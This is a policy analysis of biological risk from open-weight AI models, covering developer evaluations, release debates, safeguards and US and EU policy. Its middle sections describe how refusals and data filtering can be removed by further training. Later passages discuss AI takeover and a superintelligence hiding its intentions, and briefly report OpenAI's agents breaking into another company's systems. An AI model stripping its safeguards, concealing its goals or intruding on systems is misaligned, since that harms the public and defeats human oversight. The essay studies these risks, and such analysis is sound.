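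The assumed attacker matters as much. Zhang complains that developers often leave this vague, and proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model that is no help to a novice working for a weekend might help a trained group a lot over a year.

The formula also leaves out access. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so an equally capable open model could help people there even though it adds nothing elsewhere. Marginal risk depends on both how many people gain an ability and how much each gains.

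### How small steps add up

The test has a serious weakness when it compares each new model with the last one released, because every release can pass even if hardly anyone would have approved the total increase at once. Suppose a developer accepts a release if it raises a novice's chance of success by no more than a tenth. If each release raises it by the full tenth, the chance will be about 2.6 times its original level after ten releases (1.1¹⁰) and 6.7 times after 20.

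A fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI's "High" threshold, for example, compares a model with the tools of 2021, so small gains add up until a model reaches the threshold. But eventually a model can reach a fixed threshold even if it adds nothing to what people can already download. Blocking that model would deprive users of its benefits without making anyone safer.

A sensible policy would use both comparisons, one to judge each release and the other to track the total. Individual developers have little reason to track the total because their own contributions always look small, so a government or industry body would probably have to do it.

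### How developers have applied the test

The most demanding published assessment is OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, released with gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological tasks related to creating threats, gave them web access, and compared them with closed and open models. These versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company rated below its "High" threshold. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities" without substantially advancing what the best of them could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

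This worst-case approach is right for a model that other people will be able to alter, but the comparison with o3, the baseline, is less reassuring. By Zhang's account, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI put o3 below "High", but o3 had also outscored most expert virologists. Zhang says the paper concluded that the release could add biological risk, whereas OpenAI emphasised that any increase would be marginal. Both descriptions are fair, because the test found a possible small increase and OpenAI decided to accept it.

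Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing and understanding software, with three open models from 2025: Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. On tests of biological and chemical knowledge and experimental design, Code World Model consistently scored at or below their level. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe and classed that risk as "moderate" under its own policy.

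Meta did not test what happens if someone retrains the model for harmful purposes. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore such tests in future. The assumption is weak, because a non-expert can download a copy that an expert has altered. The omission may not matter much for a modest coding model, but the same reasoning would be risky for a more capable one.

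The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger model, the first open-weight release from the developer Reflection. Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open models and ran each automated test three times. Beam came first on a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, with 61 per cent, and tied for third on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, with 52 per cent. It ranked eighth on two broader biology tests. It refused 64.6 per cent of high-risk biological requests, more than all but one of the other models.

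Reflection then ran a trial with 20 people who had no science background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a leading open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, and nobody did laboratory work. The mean score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median in both groups was zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. Reflection says the difference was not statistically significant and concludes that neither model materially helps novices.

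That conclusion goes further than the trial allows. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't show what either model adds to internet access. Groups of ten are also too small to detect rare successes reliably. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, there would be a 35 per cent chance that nobody in a group of ten did. The person who scored 56 may have been lucky or unusually capable, but the argument for grave risk is about such people. And if Beam's users scored lower because it refused more often, the difference could disappear once someone removed the refusals.

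Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material change from similar open models. This is easy to defend as a judgement about marginal risk, because Beam led the pathogen test by less than one point and all 13 models scored well above 31 per cent, SecureBio's reference figure for experts.

| Release | Baseline | Biological findings | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
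| gpt-oss, OpenAI (2025) | o3 and other open models | Below o3 even when trained for harm; perhaps slightly above other open models | Results supported release |
| Code World Model, Meta (2026) | Three open models from 2025 | At or below their level | "Moderate" risk, no meaningful addition |
| Beam, Reflection (2026) | 12 open models | First on one knowledge test, joint third on another, eighth on two | "Limited" risk, no material addition |

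The three assessments also show how releasing one model can raise the baseline for the next. OpenAI released gpt-oss despite a possible small increase in biological ability, and gpt-oss-120b then became part of the baseline for both Code World Model and Beam. By the time Reflection tested Beam, the baseline also included several stronger models. If the risk has risen over these releases, comparisons of this kind would not have shown it. The risk may not have risen, since models with better test scores may not be more helpful in a laboratory.

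Some developers rule out biological weapons before testing. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a medium-sized open model, considers an attacker working at home and leaves biological weapons out of its tests because they require specialised equipment. For the weapons it did test, even versions of the model with refusals removed provided nothing beyond what was already on the web. Leaving out biological weapons relies on the sceptics' argument that physical obstacles would stop the attacker. That is reasonable for a person at home, but it doesn't cover anyone with access to a laboratory.

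Even an incomplete assessment is better than what most open-weight models receive. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four approaches to testing suited to open models and reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family had been tested with all four approaches, and most had been tested with none.

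### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer that keeps its best model closed delays open access to that capability only until an open model catches up. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly since October 2025.

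Other estimates of the lag are longer. Casper and colleagues cite earlier work that put it at 6 to 12 months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and argues that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's figure, the lag would be closer to eight months than four.

A general index may also be misleading about biology. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on biological troubleshooting, less than four months after o3's release, although other open models were already close. Guerra described the open models RAND tested as quite comparable to the best closed ones. In Reflection's tests, the open GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 per cent on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, while SecureBio reported about 61 per cent for the closed GPT-6.2 Astra. The figures may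 not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest a large gap.

In four months, the developer of a closed model can watch for attempted misuse, test what the model adds to a person's work, and warn governments before the same ability becomes freely available. It can also give vaccine researchers and DNA screening companies early access. An eight-week laboratory trial would just about fit if the organisers had recruited participants in advance.

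The lead is too short to put most public defences in place. The US policy on synthetic DNA takes 340 days to phase in, nearly three times as long as the lead. Developing and distributing a vaccine would also take longer than the lead, and so would improving ventilation in public buildings. The lead helps these projects only if work on them begins before the dangerous model exists.

In Righetti's central case, AI that passed his two thresholds would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Keeping that ability out of open models for four months would avoid about 4,000 of them, assuming that closed models added no risk in the meantime and the danger was otherwise the same. That is a large benefit for one decision, but his estimates are very uncertain, and one company could achieve it alone only if no other developer released a similar model sooner.

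### Safeguards that might survive release

Even safeguards that people can remove may be worth including. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of open releases, separates opportunistic users, whom a simple obstacle may deter, from sophisticated users who will remove it. Leaving aside its terms for irreversibility, the study finds that safeguards are worth having when:

δ × *m* > *c* + *b*

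Here δ is the share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards deter, *m* is the harm from such misuse without them, *c* is the harm from slowing down people who work on defence, and *b* is the value of other benefits lost. If safeguards deter 60 per cent of misuse that would do 100 units of harm, they are worth including as long as *c* and *b* add up to less than 60. This supports shipping an open model with refusals, but refusals provide little protection against a determined attacker.

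Stopping such an attacker would take a safeguard that is hard to remove. Researchers often measure a safeguard by how much further training it withstands before the dangerous ability returns. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps of further training, while a method designed to resist tampering lasts for hundreds. The post still describes the barriers as very low, and adds that a capable AI agent might do the engineering needed to get past them. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any safeguard with enough data and training, so the realistic aim is to make that difficult.

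Filtering the training data is one of the more promising approaches. Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, whereas a model that never saw the relevant material has much less of that knowledge to extract. The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that filtering considerably reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk. The filtering required less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

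Not every attempt has worked as well. OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, so how the filtering is done may matter a great deal. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering lasts better when it removes a whole field of science rather than a narrow topic. But removing a whole field also does the most damage to legitimate use, since a model that knows little virology is not much help to a vaccine researcher. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to explain why one attempt worked and another failed.

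Even after filtering, a model may infer some of the missing information from harmless facts in its training data. An agent with web access could also look it up, although it might understand the material less well than a model trained on it. People can also train the knowledge back in. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of reversing data filtering at less than $100 at current computing prices, although the cost rises with model size. Someone would still need suitable data and the skill to use it, so filtering could stop many novices but barely slow a competent team.

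Current practice also lags behind the research. Reflection filtered sexual content, personal information and other material out of Beam's training data, but it says it will add filters tailored to individual harms in future training.

Modular training is a related idea in which a developer would try to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model and publish only the rest. Vetted researchers could use the complete model on a closed service. This might avoid the hardest choice in filtering, because the developer would not have to deprive everyone of useful virology. But it would work only if the dangerous knowledge stayed in its own part, and people could still train that knowledge back into the public version, as they can with filtering. None of the release decisions above relied on modular training.

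Casper and colleagues suggest staged release, in which developers offer limited access first so they can watch for unexpected uses and improve their safeguards before publishing the weights. The final release is no more reversible, but the developer knows more when deciding whether to go ahead.

### Open biological design tools

Developers usually publish the weights of specialised biological models, many of which come from universities rather than the companies that dominate language models. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra says open biological tools and data are more concerning than the many proprietary ones that drug companies already restrict. She also says AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds.

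Refusals are less useful here because many of these tools take a biological sequence rather than a written request that could reveal the user's purpose. Developers can instead filter the training data, as Evo's developers did. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested this kind of safeguard on models based on ESM-2, an open family of protein models, and found that it tended to affect larger models more. Chan and colleagues describe another method for genomic models, which changes the weights to make further training less effective at restoring restricted abilities.

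A rule covering only open language models would leave these tools available, including to anyone with a closed AI agent that can operate them.

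## How beliefs about the risk map onto positions on open release

In the public dispute of 2026, how much someone fears AI-assisted biological attacks often doesn't predict whether they support open weights. Amodei thinks there is a serious risk of a major attack, yet he rejects a ban on open-weight models. OpenAI treats its leading models as a possible biological danger and has signed a letter against restricting open ones. Two Republican committee chairmen want Chinese open models out of US government systems, mainly because of cybersecurity and dependence on China.

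### What lies between the belief and a policy

Someone who thinks AI makes an attack much more likely needs four more premises before concluding that governments should restrict open release:

1. Publishing the weights adds to the risk from closed models and from open models already in circulation.
2. A restriction would bind the developers whose models matter.
3. The benefits lost would be smaller than the harm avoided.
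4. No cheaper measure would do the same work.

On added risk, the developers that have published assessments found at most a small increase over existing models, though small increases can accumulate.

Whether a restriction would bind the right developers depends largely on China. Reuters' *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington* (November 2026) describes open-weight AI as now dominated by Chinese companies. A 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found no American open model that competes at the price and performance customers want. A US-only restriction would therefore leave most leading open models untouched, although it would matter if a US developer were about to release a much better one.

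Chinese developers sometimes limit what their open models can do. Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (October 2026). The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 per cent. It still outscored its predecessor, and nobody has independently verified the results. The precautions covered hacking, not biology, but Moonshot has accepted that an open model can be too capable in a dangerous field.

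Nobody has measured the benefits of open models well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of their economic effect and had to reason from related cases, such as an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2 per cent to national output in the long run. Limiting only the most capable models would sacrifice only a fraction of those benefits, because companies could go on using the rest and would hardly notice the difference for many ordinary tasks.

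In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026), Guerra writes that her team groups its defences under four aims: managing access to information, keeping materials from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and tracing its source. Only the first directly concerns what AI models tell people. A person can fear AI-assisted attacks and still think the next dollar or law should go to synthesis screening. The usual reply is that these measures add to one another, so having one is no reason to refuse another. That is right if both are cheap, but less convincing if one is very expensive.

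If each of the four premises is 70 per cent likely and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is only 24 per cent. Someone who is quite sure of the danger can therefore reasonably be unsure whether a restriction is justified. A restriction could still be worth having at those odds if the harm it might prevent were large enough.

The belief isn't necessary for wanting limits either. People who worry about hacking, censorship or reliance on a rival state can want to restrict Chinese models without having any view on biological risk. An article in Lawfare treats the spread of bioweapons as a real risk of open weights, but not the largest issue they raise.

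### The open letter of July 2026

The dispute intensified when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of leading US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (July 2026). The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

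On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. They make four main arguments:

- **Access:** start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying the highest prices for every task.
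- **Competition:** rivalry among developers, cloud companies and chip makers lowers costs and spreads the gains from AI.
- **Control:** customers can keep their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier.
- **Cyber defence:** attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and many outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses.

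The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model once they publish it and altered copies are hard to trace. They argue that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, to pay for shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

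The signatories never mention biology, which leaves their argument incomplete because their point about cyber defence doesn't carry over easily. If a model can find a flaw in a program, the program's owner can use the same model to find and repair it, often within days. Defence against a virus takes much longer, even if a model helps to design the vaccine. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule would let governments learn from experience with hacking, where small incidents are common, but for a pandemic it could mean waiting until one had happened.

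The letter doesn't reliably show what its signatories believe about biological risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had signed the letter asking for compulsory synthesis screening seven weeks before their companies signed this one. In September OpenAI also endorsed three bills, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026). These positions are compatible if one thinks attacks are best stopped at some point other than the publication of a model, which means rejecting the fourth premise, that no less burdensome measure would be enough.

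Commercial interest explains who signed at least as well as beliefs about biological risk do. Open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, and many of the smaller signatories build their products on them. Google and OpenAI fit this explanation less well because they earn money from closed models. They abstained at first, then signed a day or two after publication.

### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an adviser to the White House on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its closed-model business. Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

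His greater fear is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for military domination or to repress its own people. He says it doesn't matter whether such a model has open weights, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to an army or a security service. His second fear is that AI is misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or pursues goals its makers did not intend. Here he thinks open weights may well be worse than closed ones. But he thinks banning US companies from using Chinese open models would protect nobody, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

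Instead, he wants to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, deter industrial-scale distillation, and require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons made with AI threaten China too.

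Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and at least some of the benefits to competition. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and he thinks tests should decide both questions. The two documents are therefore closer than the dispute around them suggested. Neither supports a general ban, and both call for legal action against illicit distillation. They differ on whether a government should examine a model before anyone can download it.

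One difficulty with his proposal is what happens to a model that fails the test. A developer with a closed model could add filters, limit access to vetted users and try again. A developer that wants to publish weights has fewer remedies, because users can remove most safeguards. The same test could therefore stop an open release while only delaying a closed one. Although the test would not ban open models as a category, it might effectively ban them at the frontier if they kept improving. That depends on whether safeguards that survive release, such as data filtering or modular training, turn out to work.

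### How many deaths are at stake

Whether the harm avoided exceeds the benefits lost depends on the size of the harm, and here people who agree about the danger can still be far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, experts' median estimate for an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent a year when they imagined certain advances in AI. That is a rise of 1.2 percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the rise came from open release and the rest from closed models and other tools. The last row uses the death toll of COVID-19, roughly 30 million, with a much smaller rise in probability:

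| Assumption | Rise in yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the rise in the survey | 1.2 points | 100,000 | 1,200 |
| A quarter of it, from open release | 0.3 points | 100,000 | 300 |
| Open release makes a COVID-sized pandemic slightly likelier | 0.1 points | 30 million | 30,000 |

The rise in the last row is a third of the rise in the row above it, but the expected loss is 100 times as large because the assumed death toll is so much higher. The survey question covered any epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, so using that number as the toll gives a minimum expected loss. Nobody knows how many more people a typical man-made epidemic would kill.

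These differences are large enough to change a policy. Suppose each death counts as a loss of $1 million to $10 million, a range that allows for wider economic damage. Then 300 deaths a year would be a loss of $0.3 billion to $3 billion, and the benefits of capable open models would outweigh it if they added a few thousandths of 1 per cent to a world economy of more than $100 trillion. At 30,000 deaths, the loss would be $30 billion to $300 billion, and the benefits would have to reach 0.03 to 0.3 per cent of the world economy. A person could therefore change their position on open release without changing their mind about whether AI helps attackers.

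### A high estimate without a call for a ban

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made one of the gravest public estimates of the risk in mid-2025 but still declined to campaign against open release. He estimated that if developers published models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, about 100,000 more people a year would die in expectation than if only well-protected closed models had that ability. He stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

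Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. Greenblatt thought open models of this kind would raise that chance by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. A rise of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires a rise of about 0.33 points or some chance of pandemics much worse than COVID-19. He allowed for these worse pandemics, and for early attacks that attract publicity and imitators.

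He says this harm alone would make release harmful overall. The ordinary benefits would have to add about 0.1 to 1 per cent to economic output to make up for it, and he doubts that they would. But he is more worried about extremely powerful AI systems escaping human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected loss from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of all people. He thinks open weights reduce this larger danger because they let researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study their inner workings, and may make the public more aware of what AI can do.

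He thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the harms. But he would not advocate release, because the loss of life would be large and the benefit is uncertain, and he tells readers not to take his argument as an endorsement. He also thinks that people mainly concerned about a larger catastrophe should not campaign against release at this level of ability. In his view, a company that released such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively. It should at least test the model properly, filter virology out of its training data and argue publicly for better synthesis screening. He expects open release to do more harm than good at higher levels of ability, such as AI that greatly speeds up AI research or the development of new weapons.

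The comparison depends almost entirely on the estimated risk of AI takeover. Twenty per cent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, which is 16,000 times the expected yearly deaths from release. Open weights would therefore need to reduce the takeover risk by only one part in 16,000 to offset each year of those deaths. Someone who thought the takeover risk was a thousand times smaller would need them to reduce it by about 6 per cent a year, which is much harder to believe. It is also uncertain whether open weights would reduce the risk at all. Greenblatt grants that they could speed up AI development outside the leading companies, and if that raised the takeover risk even slightly, the supposed benefit would become a further harm.

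One objection is that safety researchers have made little use of the largest open models. A commenter who looked for research using the full-sized DeepSeek models found very little, because most people worked with versions small enough to run cheaply. Small models will probably become dangerous later than large ones, and developers can filter biology out of them at less commercial cost. If so, publishing only small models would preserve most of the research benefit and avoid most of the risk. The reply was that larger models should become more useful to researchers as the software for studying them improves. That is plausible, but both the benefit and the deaths it is weighed against are then forecasts.

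### Waiting for a warning

Scott Alexander takes a neutral position for a different reason in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He thinks that open-weight AI is probably unsustainable in the long run, but that trying to ban it in advance would fail and use up political influence. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after them, so advocates should focus on dangers that will give no warning. He includes a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

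He thinks there will probably be a warning before AI makes biological terrorism far more deadly. Most attackers have been incompetent, and the median non-state incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Before AI makes attacks 1,000 times as effective, it will make them twice as effective. An anthrax letter campaign that would have killed one person might then kill two, and governments would panic and ban everything.

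He considers the strongest counterargument to be that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the short interval between a twofold and a thousandfold improvement. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that AI-assisted hacking will alarm governments in any case.

Some rough numbers show how much the timing matters. Going from twice to 1,000 times as effective takes about nine doublings, or three years if effectiveness doubles every four months. Righetti counted about one public ricin incident in the United States every three years. At that rate, there would be a 37 per cent chance of no attempt in those three years, and therefore no warning from biology. Alexander expects attempts to become more frequent but doesn't say by how much. If their number doubled, the chance would fall to about 14 per cent.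 If effectiveness doubled only once a year, the interval would last nine years, and the chance of no attempt would be about 5 per cent even at Righetti's rate. Nobody has measured how fast AI makes attacks more effective, and an attack would serve as a warning only if investigators discovered that AI had helped.

A ban after the first attack also could not remove copies that people had already downloaded. Suppose lawmakers took a year to act and the effectiveness of AI-assisted attacks doubled every four months. If the warning came when attacks were twice as effective as before, the models in circulation by the time of the ban would make them 16 times as effective. If it came at 250 times, the figure would be 2,000 times. Alexander's plan therefore needs an early warning, not just one before the worst attack. Greenblatt's point about imitators complicates the plan further, because the small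 attack that prompts governments to act could also prompt other people to try.

Events since July are a weak test of Alexander's political claim. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and within days there was a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). But in November a business group was still asking for the government to be given the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The incident quickly led to a proposal but not a law. It also involved closed models and killed nobody, so a fatal biological attack might bring a much stronger response.

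### What each policy asks people to believe

| Policy | What a supporter needs to believe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Release adds little risk, helps defenders as much as attackers, or can't be stopped | No remedy if a published model proves dangerous |
| Testing with a release threshold | Tests can identify dangerous models in time, and developers everywhere will take part | Results closest to a real attack are slow and costly to obtain |
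| Delayed or tiered release | Defences or knowledge improve enough during the delay | Another developer may publish sooner |
| Export controls | The main danger is abroad, and chips or access still limit it | Little effect on attackers at home or on published weights |
| A ban | The added harm is very large, and the ban would bind foreign developers too | Law-abiding users lose most |

People can oppose limits on open release without believing that AI is harmless. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* accepts that Chinese open models could do serious damage in the future, but calls enforcing a ban futile and recommends preparing for a world in which powerful models are free to download. This is a strong objection to a ban by one country, but a weaker one to an agreement among the developers able to train the most capable models, because so few parties would have to comply.

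Testing models against a threshold appeals to people who are unsure, because it postpones the decision until there is evidence. Its supporters can disagree about how dangerous today's models are, but they have to agree on what result would block a release. Sceptics and people worried about the risk already disagree over evidence such as a high score on a written test. If the threshold is based on a model's knowledge, sceptics will say it blocks harmless models. If it is based on laboratory trials, each trial will take months, and companies will press for an answer sooner.

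Some proposals for delayed or tiered release aim to increase openness, and others aim to restrict it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* wants more open American models. It would give leading laboratories the protection from competition law that they have asked Congress for, so that they can cooperate against security threats. In exchange, they would publish capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper concedes that only a narrow range of models would be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' own secrets. A European proposal by Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only when there is credible evidence that developers can control a model's risks. The American plan will seem cautious enough to someone who expects small harms,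 but someone who gives weight to a COVID-sized pandemic is more likely to want the European one.

Export controls can restrict chips, access to closed models or published weights, and the arguments differ for each. Amodei says that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but says they did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open models, partly because better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. Both can be right, since a model some months behind the leaders may still be good enough to help an attacker.

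Access controls are easier to impose on closed models than on open ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. A developer could not do the same with a model whose weights were already published. Controls on open models would require developers to verify who downloads them, which, according to Just Security, would defeat the purpose of open access while doing little to prevent domestic misuse.

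Supporting a ban depends on more beliefs than any other position does, which may be why so few people in this dispute openly ask for one. "Ban" can also mean very different policies. Barring government agencies from using Chinese models protects government data, while barring companies from using them reduces dependence on China. Neither stops someone planning an attack from downloading a model. Only a ban on publishing dangerous models could do that, and it would have to apply in the country where the developer works.

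### Policy in the United States and the European Union

The Trump administration supports open-weight models. On 4 August it told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test such models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave more details the next day, citing US press reports. An executive order from June lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. Submission is voluntary, and the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Officials might review an exempt open model later if its abilities increased sharply.

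By that description, hacking ability triggers testing, so a model could be the best in the world at virology and still fall outside the framework. The government also examines some open models outside the framework. In July the US and British AI testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), but it too was about hacking.

Most current US proposals on open models concern China. The administration is considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (November 2026), though officials have so far stopped short of restrictions. The two House chairmen want to go further by banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure,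 according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. DeepSeek's technology is already barred from civilian agencies. The chairmen also want more computing power for American developers of open models, so their plan would probably increase the number of capable open models worldwide.

Congress has moved in the same direction with the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which advanced in early September and would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

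The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, is closer to what Amodei wants. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would set duties according to what a system can do. Developers of the most capable models would have to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. The bill would also override some state laws on AI safety. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, and may proceed without her Republican partner. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so the bill could change again.

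Export policy is also unsettled. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Members of both parties are trying to add tighter controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China.

The European Union's AI Act applies to both open and closed general-purpose models. It exempts developers of open models from some documentation duties unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose such risks must assess and reduce them however they release the models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to comply and includes biological weapons among the risks developers should examine. Özcan and colleagues note that the code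 takes into account how hard it is to monitor an open model after release. It therefore puts more weight on safeguards before publication, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model. The EU's approach is close to requiring testing without setting a fixed biological threshold for release, and developers still make much of the judgement about when a model is too dangerous to publish.

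## What evidence could settle the question

Any rule that holds back dangerous models needs some agreement about what evidence would show that a model is dangerous. People on opposite sides could agree on this before the results come in. They differ largely over three factual questions: whether models help people succeed in a laboratory, whether other obstacles would stop an attack anyway, and how much of an expert's work AI can do. For each question, the table lists results that ought to change a reasonable person's mind.

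| Crux | Should move a sceptic | Should move a worried person | Can anyone obtain it safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uplift | Novices with a current model finish a harmless project about five times as often as novices with only the internet, and a second team repeats the result | Large trials of successive models, with trained people as well as novices, rule out even a doubling | Yes, using harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones |
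| Other barriers | Investigators find serious plots in which AI supplied the missing skill and little else stood in the way | Case files show that capable plotters gave up or failed for reasons AI can't change, and audits show that controls on materials work | Partly, since nobody can run a trial of intent |
| Autonomy | Beginners with an AI agent finish an unfamiliar project and recover from a fault that no manual describes | Agents improve for years on computer tasks while beginners' laboratory results stay flat | Yes for harmless work, but not for the design of a new human pathogen |

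### How many people a trial needs

In the Active Site trial, about 6 per cent of participants completed the core tasks. When successes are this rare, the size of trial required depends heavily on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. A standard formula gives the number of people in each group:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

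Here *p*₁ is the success rate without a model, *p*₂ the rate with one, and *p̄* the average of the two. The figure 1.96 sets a 5 per cent significance level, so a useless model would appear to make a difference about one time in 20. The figure 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size (the power).

| Success without a model | Success with a model | People in each group |
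|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 5% | 25% | 49 |
| 30% | 60% | 42 |

A trial of 153 people could therefore detect a fivefold effect but would usually miss a doubling. A fourfold effect is at the limit of what it could detect, and exact methods for small counts need somewhat more people than this formula gives.

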